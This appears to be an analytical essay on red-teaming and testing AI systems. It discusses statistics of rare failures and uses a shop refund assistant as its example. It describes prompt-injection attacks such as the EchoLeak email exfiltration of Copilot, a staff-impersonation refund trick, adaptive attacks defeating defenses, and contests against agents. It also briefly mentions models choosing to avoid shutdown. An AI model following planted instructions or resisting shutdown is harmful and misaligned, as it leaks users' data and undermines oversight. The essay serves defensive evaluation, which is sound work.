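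The choice of requests also affects the result. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered one of the ten requests on political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that gave helpful answers to the two acceptable requests would have looked less safe.

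Judges can also distort a comparison even when everything else is equal. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then:

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed. On the first system, the judge recognizes 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. On the second, it recognizes 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. The second system looks much safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

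A fair comparison therefore needs the same goals, access and number of attempts, and a judge whose errors are known for each system. Srivastava and colleagues warn that even then, a second run of the same exercise may give a different rate because the target's replies vary. A team that only wants to find and fix flaws doesn't need the rate, since one reproducible improper refund is enough to show that the shop has a problem.

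### Similar kinds of testing

Several other methods also involve hostile or unusual inputs.

| Method | What testers do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Find and exploit security flaws in an agreed part of a system | Try to reach the order records through the website |
| Fuzzing | Have a program send masses of random or malformed inputs and watch for faults | Send the payment code refund requests with impossible dates |
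| Capability elicitation | Bring out the most that a model can do, often without its safeguards | See whether the model can produce a convincing fake receipt |
| Static set of hostile prompts | Send the same fixed list to every system or version | Rerun 200 known refund tricks |
| Red-teaming | Pursue an attacker's goal and adapt to each response | Get an improper refund by any route the rules allow |

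The methods overlap. A red-team exercise may include a penetration test, and Best-of-N resembles fuzzing in that it makes random changes, though it also uses a judge. OpenAI also uses "red teaming" for work that is largely capability elicitation, as when it asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. The distinction is still useful because elicitation shows what a model can do, while red-teaming shows whether an attacker can get it to do so despite the safeguards.

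A test by Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and governments, falls on the border between red-teaming and a static test. In September 2026, the company sent 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks to six models. People wrote the prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, a model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. All the leading closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

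*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) presents the test as part of the company's red-teaming, but the test was a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Each was a single message written in advance, so nobody could respond to a refusal. An advantage of the fixed set is that every model faced the same requests. Judging errors alone could explain the gap between 44% and under 1% only if the judge had wrongly flagged over two-fifths of one model's replies and hardly any of another's. Smaller gaps are less reliable because judging errors could more easily explain them.

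The rest of Scale's method is closer to red-teaming. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having security experts judge what it builds. They also score whole conversations, because a test of single messages can't catch attackers who split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

Their scoring addresses a problem peculiar to security, where defenders and attackers ask for the same tools. Graders first score the request without seeing the reply, because a more dangerous reply makes the request look more malicious. They then score the reply by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code, while one who gets working code only has to point it at a target.

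The two scores together determine the severity. If a user asks for a tool to scan their own code for weaknesses, supplying one that also works for attacks is a medium finding. Supplying the same tool is a critical finding if the user has named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score if testers measured only the attack success rate. The testers therefore write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

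### The dispute over the definition

By October 2023 the term "red-teaming" had become very broad. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) observed that in AI it now included any program that let users look for prompts that cause bad outputs. That month's executive order covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior as well as security flaws. When NIST asked for advice on carrying out the order, some groups wanted to divide the field.

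In *Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, proposed keeping "AI red-teaming" for security, privacy and intellectual property, and using "AI testing" for whether a tool works properly and its outputs are safe. It worried that interest in harmful outputs would overshadow ordinary cybersecurity. Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, also emphasized the distinction between security and other concerns. In its own summary, the Council added that either kind of testing should be only one part of a program that also includes risk assessment and plans for handling incidents.

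Separate guidance for separate harms makes sense, but the proposed division splits a single activity into two categories. A tester might use the same false identity to get a refund, which is a security failure, and to get an abusive reply, which is an output failure. Dividing tests by whether the tester adapts avoids that problem.

In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), Spring and Bawa, officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treated red-teaming as part of AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), and AI TEVV as part of the testing that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. They argued that AI's supposedly new problems with safety and unpredictability are old ones. Faulty software in a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, killed patients in the 1980s, and ordinary programs can also behave unpredictably when operations happen in the wrong order. The safety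 argument is stronger than the one about unpredictability, because a language model varies its answers by design and has no full specification to test against. But their practical advice, that companies should adapt their existing testing processes before building parallel ones, doesn't depend on AI being just like other software. A draft ISO/IEC specification on red-teaming similarly aligns its methods with an existing software-testing standard.

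*From Firewalls to Frontiers* treats AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described the preparatory stages routine in computer security. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different and that security procedures could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The paper answers that attackers will use the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. That argument is persuasive for the shop's refunds but less so for harms such as bad advice to a distressed user, where there may be no attacker. For those harms, the paper itself recommends bringing in psychologists and other specialists.

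Majumdar and colleagues define red-teaming more broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking that is open to managers and lawyers as well as engineers and covers seven stages from a system's conception to its retirement. At the design stage, a team might ask how users could come to rely on the system too much, and at retirement, what happens to the stored data. These are good questions, but if every critical discussion counts as red-teaming, a company can claim to have done it without attacking its system. Majumdar and colleagues partly guard against this by also calling for separate tests of the model and for pairing red-teaming with TEVV.

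The definition of red-teaming affects who gets legal protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that people who break an AI system's safeguards in good faith need protection, including when they are looking for discrimination or harmful advice. If a law protected only security research, someone who showed that a hiring program was biased might not qualify.

The definition of red-teaming also affects what counts as compliance. Suppose a business partner requires the shop to have its assistant red-teamed. Spring and Bawa define red-teaming as third-party evaluation, so a test by the shop's own staff would not count. Under the American Action Forum's proposal, a test by an outside team that only tried to provoke offensive replies would not count either. Majumdar and colleagues would expect someone to ask whether the assistant should issue refunds at all. Unless the contract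 specifies the threat model, the access, the testers and what the shop must do with the findings, the shop can choose whichever definition costs it least to meet.

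## What each kind of test can prove

A red-teamer can show that a system fails, and how, but can't tell from the exercise how often customers will run into the failure. A tester can estimate how often the system fails by sampling ordinary conversations.

Let the operational profile Q(x) be the probability that the shop's next conversation is x, and let F be the set of conversations that end in failure. The failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of Q(x) over all x in F. Nobody has a list of the conversations in F, but a tester can estimate the sum by drawing conversations at random according to Q and calculating the fraction that fail. If 3 out of 1,000 fail, the best estimate is 0.3%.

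A red-teamer picks conversations from a different distribution, V, which puts as much weight on F as he can. One success proves that F isn't empty and gives the developer an example to work from. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, is a sum over V, so it can't substitute for a failure rate. Neither method can prove that F is empty. Only exhaustive testing could do that, as Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*.

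### The rule of three

Suppose the shop samples n conversations and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the tester wants to know how far above. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so:

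p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean conversations the shop can claim a failure rate below 1%, and after 30,000, a rate below 1 in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than thirty patients. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would then need about 47,000 trials to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

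The trials have to be fresh draws from the operational profile. If the shop runs its 500 stored questions sixty times each, it gets 30,000 results but learns only about those 500 questions. The tester also needs an oracle that detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if it never detects some kind of failure, no number of trials can bound the rate of that kind.

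The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. For example, if the shop multiplies 3/n by the cost of a failure, it gets a pessimistic figure for its losses rather than the expected loss. The paper recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known. A shop whose payment code checks every order date has good reason to think its rate of late refunds is far below 3/n.

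### An attacker who keeps trying

The same reasoning gives an attacker's chances. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts it rises to 95%.

If all of a red team's attempts fail, that is only weak evidence that the system will withstand an attacker who can try as often as the team did. Suppose the team makes 1,000 independent attempts and none works. The rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

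Language models give attackers this opportunity because their replies to the same request can vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any tricks to get around the safeguards. With randomness turned off and one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they turned randomness on and collected 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test of single replies would have missed this difference between the two models.

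An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, so some of the rise could come from false alarms, as with Best-of-N. The judge can't have raised false alarms at a high rate on every model, because it flagged replies to only 18% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five.

The formula also requires p to be the same on every attempt, but p usually differs between goals. Suppose one attack always works on 10% of goals and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance on every goal. After one attempt per goal, the first attack can be expected to have achieved ten times as many goals as the second. After a hundred attempts per goal, the first has still achieved only 10% of the goals, while the second has achieved about 63%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling (2026)* reports such reversals between real attack methods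 and concludes that testers can't characterize an attack by its single-attempt success rate alone.

### Two faults in the refund assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant has exactly two faults, and the payment code does not yet check order dates. Fault A makes the assistant give customers the wrong deadline when their order arrived in two parcels, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary chats. Fault B makes it pay a late refund to someone who claims to be a store manager checking the refund function. Ordinary customers almost never say this, so the fault appears in only 1 of every 10 million ordinary chats, but the claim works in half of deliberate attempts.

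If a quality tester samples 1,000 ordinary chats, the probability of seeing fault A at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For fault B, it is about 0.01%. The tester would need around 30 million chats for a 95% chance of seeing fault B.

A red-teamer makes 100 attempts to get an improper refund by posing as staff. The chance that every attempt misses fault B is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. But he may never trigger fault A, because he has no reason to ask about split deliveries. Even if each attempt had the same 1-in-1,000 chance of triggering it as an ordinary chat, his chance of seeing it at least once would be less than 10%.

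What is left after a repair depends on which fault the shop fixes:

| Faults fixed | Failures per 10 million ordinary chats | Success per deliberate attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10,001 | 50% |
| A only | 1 | 50% |
| B only | 10,000 | 0% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Fixing B improves the ordinary failure rate by about 0.01%, too little for any realistic sample to detect. Fixing A makes the assistant ten thousand times more reliable for ordinary customers but does nothing to stop a fraudster.

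The figure for fault B is also much less stable than the one for fault A. At 2,000 chats a day, A causes two failures a day, and B would cause one in nearly fourteen years. If someone posts the trick on a forum and 1% of chats become attempts to use it, B causes ten improper refunds a day. B's failures increase without any change to the assistant because the operational profile has changed, and the shop's 30,000 clean trials came from the old profile.

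### Finding more failures can leave a less reliable system

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two approaches to software testing. In operational testing, the tester samples inputs as users would supply them and sees whether any failures occur. In debug testing, the tester deliberately looks for failures. Red-teaming resembles debug testing, but so do many ordinary quality tests, such as trying an order exactly thirty days old.

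Most earlier comparisons had asked which approach was more likely to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues asked which left the more reliable program after programmers had fixed everything the tests found. In their model, each fault has a failure rate q, the chance that an ordinary input sets it off, and a detection rate d, the chance that a debug test does. After T debug tests and perfect repairs, a fault adds on average this much to the remaining failure rate:

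q × (1 − d)ᵀ

Operational tests detect a fault as often as users would encounter it, so d equals q for these tests. For the refund assistant, testing 1,000 sampled chats reduces the expected failure rate in ordinary use from about 0.001 to 0.00037. A hundred attacks that never trigger fault A leave that rate at 0.001.

In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare," testers keep finding and fixing failures, with apparent success, but the program gets no more reliable in use. One of their examples shows that skill at finding failures may not help much. A program has one large fault, which affects 1% of ordinary inputs, and five small ones, which affect 0.1% each, so its failure rate is 1.5%. The goal is to get the rate down to 1%, which the programmers can do by fixing either the large fault or all five small ones. Each testing approach gets six tests.

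| Approach | Finds at least one fault | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 9% | 6% |
| Debug testing, certain to find each small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small fault | nearly 100% | 18% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small fault | 97% | 4% |

In the last row, half of the debug tester's tests for small faults find one, which is excellent by ordinary standards. He almost always has something to report, but he reaches the goal less often than a tester who just imitates users.

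Other examples favor debug testing, at least at first. In one, a program has a large fault that debug testing is good at finding and nineteen small ones that it nearly always misses. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000, operational testing has brought the rate down to 0.0007, while debug testing has only reached 0.0019 because the large fault is gone and it rarely finds the small ones. The better method can therefore change during a project, and Frankl and colleagues point out that the tester won't know when, because that depends on faults nobody has found.

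For systems that are already very reliable, debug testing may be the only approach with some hope of improving them further, because sampling finds no failures when they are rare enough. But debug testing can't show how reliable the program has become, even if the testers have a good record of finding faults.

The model leaves out several things that matter for red-teaming. It assumes perfect repairs, a perfect oracle and independent tests, but a red-teamer's attempts are not independent. Most importantly, it measures a fault only by how often it causes failures. Fault B is negligible on that measure, although one fraudster could use it repeatedly. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that consequences vary greatly and suggest applying the analysis separately to failures of each severity. That is sensible for the shop, which could tolerate many clumsy apologies but few improper refunds.

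### The limits of proving very high reliability

A determined team can run thirty thousand simulated conversations. Aircraft makers have a much harder problem, which two papers examined in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

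Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years.

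The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that versions of an aircraft program fail independently, testers would need as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. Likewise, a shop that has one language model check another's refunds can't multiply their error rates without evidence that they go wrong on different conversations.

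Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but testers can run quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that handled one input a day could reach the aircraft standard in about 1.3 years of testing. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, since systems that receive inputs slowly usually take longer to process each one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate and the program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

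t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running a billion more, it must first run a billion without failing. An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a strong belief in the program, and then most of the confidence comes from that belief rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for grounds for such a belief, such as a developer's good record or a formal proof about the design, and concluded that these helped, but not nearly enough to provide the confidence that testing could not.

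Continued debugging brings diminishing returns because common faults show up early, and the later ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. In data from one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Reliability improved less than fourfold for almost twelve times as much testing. In a study of some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

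Every repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Even a new sentence in the assistant's instructions can alter any reply, so a cautious tester would restart the count toward 30,000 after each change.

They advised designing the rest of the system so that it does not need such reliability from complex software. British guidance for nuclear plants, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. A date check in the payment code gives the shop the same kind of protection.

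Looking back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results were now in doubt because the test equipment or the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, could be wrong. They also objected to being credited with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for. Popular language models answer billions of queries a day, so a failure rate of one in a billion can still mean several failures daily. To support such a rate by sampling alone, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure and a trustworthy verdict on each.

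### Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests

Some researchers have tried to get around this by extracting more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful reply, even if it didn't produce one when tested. An ordinary test records only whether a reply was harmful, so a thousand clean results look the same whether the system is nowhere near failing or very close to it. Elicitation probabilities can distinguish these cases.

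The method uses the most dangerous test queries to predict how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set:

1. Testers draw a set of queries, usually between 100 and 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
3. They convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does.
4. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
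5. To predict the worst of n queries, they extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 refund tricks, and the tenth best works 0.1% of the time and the best works 1% of the time. Between those two, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Reducing it by another third forecasts a success rate of about 4.6% for the best of 10,000 tricks, and doing so once more forecasts about 13% for the best of 100,000.

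Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used a small part of these to make the forecast, then compared it with the result for a much larger part. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts must have been very far off. These errors were mostly in tiny probabilities, though, and forecasts differed from the true probabilities by less than 0.02 on average.

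A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of standing instructions of the kind a business might give a model. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to avoid being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in open-ended conversations.

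The forecasts were less useful for planning attacks. A red team with a fixed budget might choose between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer, better ones. The forecasts were right about which model to use 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

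For misuse, Jones and colleagues usually measured a proxy for harm, the probability that the model would output one exact sentence of instructions. This takes little compute but ignores every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test, they sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

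The larger limitation is that the test queries and later queries must come from the same source. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real ones may. The method can therefore predict what happens when people send a hundred times as many queries of a known kind, but can't predict fault B if nobody in the test thought of posing as a manager. They also point out that searching for failures instead can turn up behavior too rare ever to occur in use, or miss behavior because the testers looked in the wrong place.

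Angell and colleagues consider the stand-ins a limitation of that work and propose a more direct way to measure the chance of a harmful reply to a given query. They alter a copy of the model to make it less safe, collect its replies, and weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. If the copy gives a certain harmful reply 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence of that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. A developer can do this, but a shop that rents its model usually can't, because the method requires access to the model's internal workings. They also found that harmless-looking wording changes could alter the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one query may be of little use for the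 next customer's version of it.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to find failures and estimate how common they are, using only the model's replies. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, makes variations on them and repeats the process, recording what share survives each round. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and a fifth of the last group is extreme enough to count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on overlong or repetitive replies and got an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities allow a fair comparison between models given the same prompts, but the paper warns against reading them as failure rates in actual use, because the random prompts come from a mathematical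 procedure and not from customers.

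## Failures that standard quality testing misses

The shop's assistant may pass all its release tests and still fail when a customer tries to cheat it, as the false store manager does. It may also have a fault so rare that no sample the shop can afford would include it. Or it may do harm that nobody thought to forbid, in which case the conversation would still pass the tests. The evidence is strongest for attacks, because researchers can pay people to attack a system and count how often they succeed.

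### The data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files the employee has permission to open. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, which it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that could let an outsider steal information from those files by sending the employee a single email.

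*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the system will read. In this case, an email to an employee contained instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about his work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Confidential information went to the attacker's server as soon as the reply appeared on the employee's screen, without a click.

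Copilot's ordinary functions worked as designed. It found messages that seemed relevant, combined them with files the employee could open, and wrote an answer. A quality tester checking those functions would have seen no failure. Testing with a sample of ordinary mail wouldn't have revealed one either, since people don't normally write emails to other people's AI assistants.

Microsoft had three defenses against this kind of attack: a program that screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a browser rule that limited where content could come from. Each stopped the basic version of the attack it was built for, but outside red-teamers at Aim found a way past all three when thousands of businesses were already using Copilot. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said the researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned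 (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. The case shows that a leak was possible, but Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists no known exploitation.

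Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a working commercial system. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which data leaked when the user clicked a link. The two accounts are compatible if EchoLeak was new because it required no click. So a stored test for the older attack could have passed while EchoLeak still worked.

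Gruss blamed a basic flaw in the design of agents, which process trusted and untrusted text together. If he is right, fixing one route of attack will leave others open. Microsoft has since recorded more flaws that could cause the same product to disclose information. One of them, *CVE-2026-42824*, also let an outsider inject commands, and Microsoft has fixed it too.

### Static tests and adaptive attackers

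Developers usually test a defense against prompt injections or jailbreaks on a static set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and adapted it. They had three automated methods, which improve an attack based on the results of earlier versions, and also held a contest with more than 500 people.

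Most of the defenses now failed more than 90% of the time. For two that work by making the user's own request more prominent, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to over 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%.

Some of the increase comes from giving the attacker more computing power and information. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked filters, they let the attacking program see how confident the filter was. Extra attempts also raise any success rate, but a real attacker can make them too. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the increase.

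*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less to work with. Its program plants an instruction in something an agent will read, such as a hotel review, and receives only the rate at which the agent obeyed it. A language model then analyzes why earlier versions failed and writes a new one, with six rounds for each goal. The table shows some results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

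| Defense | What it does | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Screens text for planted instructions | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Screens text for planted instructions | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Has a language model remove planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's perfect score on the static attack is weak evidence of how well it works. This modest attacker succeeded 28% of the time, and the better-equipped one in Nasr and colleagues' tests succeeded 71% of the time, although the two groups' test conditions also differed in other ways. With a more resistant model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack on PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time.

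A good score against a static attack may come from the model rather than the defense. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so almost any defense added to that model would have looked excellent.

The wording of the user's request also mattered. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17% of the time when the user said exactly what to do, but 54% when the user told the agent to act on something it would read, such as a to-do list. An attacker can make a planted instruction look like another item on the list. If the shop tested its assistant only with precise requests, it would underestimate the risk when a clerk says "deal with this morning's emails".

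*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports higher success rates for adaptive attacks than for static ones, though the gaps are smaller than Nasr and colleagues found. On one small model, the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

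Static tests still miss attacks that work on newer and stronger models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judging models agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. For models like these, a static test now mainly measures resistance to attacks that developers have already dealt with.

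Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why static tests, which use public lists of known attacks, are misleading. The lists are small, and developers often use known attacks to design or train their defenses, so a defense may learn to recognize those examples rather than attacks in general. Real attackers also have an incentive to try attacks that aren't on the lists.

The most effective defenses worked without having to recognize an attack. In Ma, Li and colleagues' tests, the strongest was CaMeL, which tracks where information came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. It also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Two other systems that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, were fairly effective and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, though some of the researchers who ran the tests also built ROPE.

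Ordinary code can prevent leaks that a model fails to prevent itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a check in the application's code, which examined each reply before the user saw it and blocked every leak in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works best when the developer knows exactly which information must stay secret.

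### Public contests against AI agents

The studies of defenses mostly used automated attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) instead reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. The agents were built on 22 leading models and placed in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, contestants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

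Contest participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their stated policies, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The published average of 12.7% is higher because it divides successes by sessions, and one session could include several attempts. Every model broke policy repeatedly, on every kind of behavior the contest targeted.

Automated judges first decided whether each attack succeeded, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants had little reason to appeal a verdict in their favor, so some of the 62,000 successes may be false. Still, nearly all of them would have to be false to change the conclusion that people could break these agents.

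Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for hostile messages typed into the chat. If the shop's assistant reads documents that customers upload, a tester who only types hostile messages will miss the more dangerous kind of attack.

Gray Swan's next contest of this kind focused on planted instructions and added the requirement that attackers keep the user from noticing the agent's harmful action. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rates are not evidence of progress since the first contest, because the task was different and the second contest counted attempts instead of sessions.

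Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Contestants kept succeeding against each model at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that they were running out of attacks that worked. Some of these successes came from reusing attacks. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

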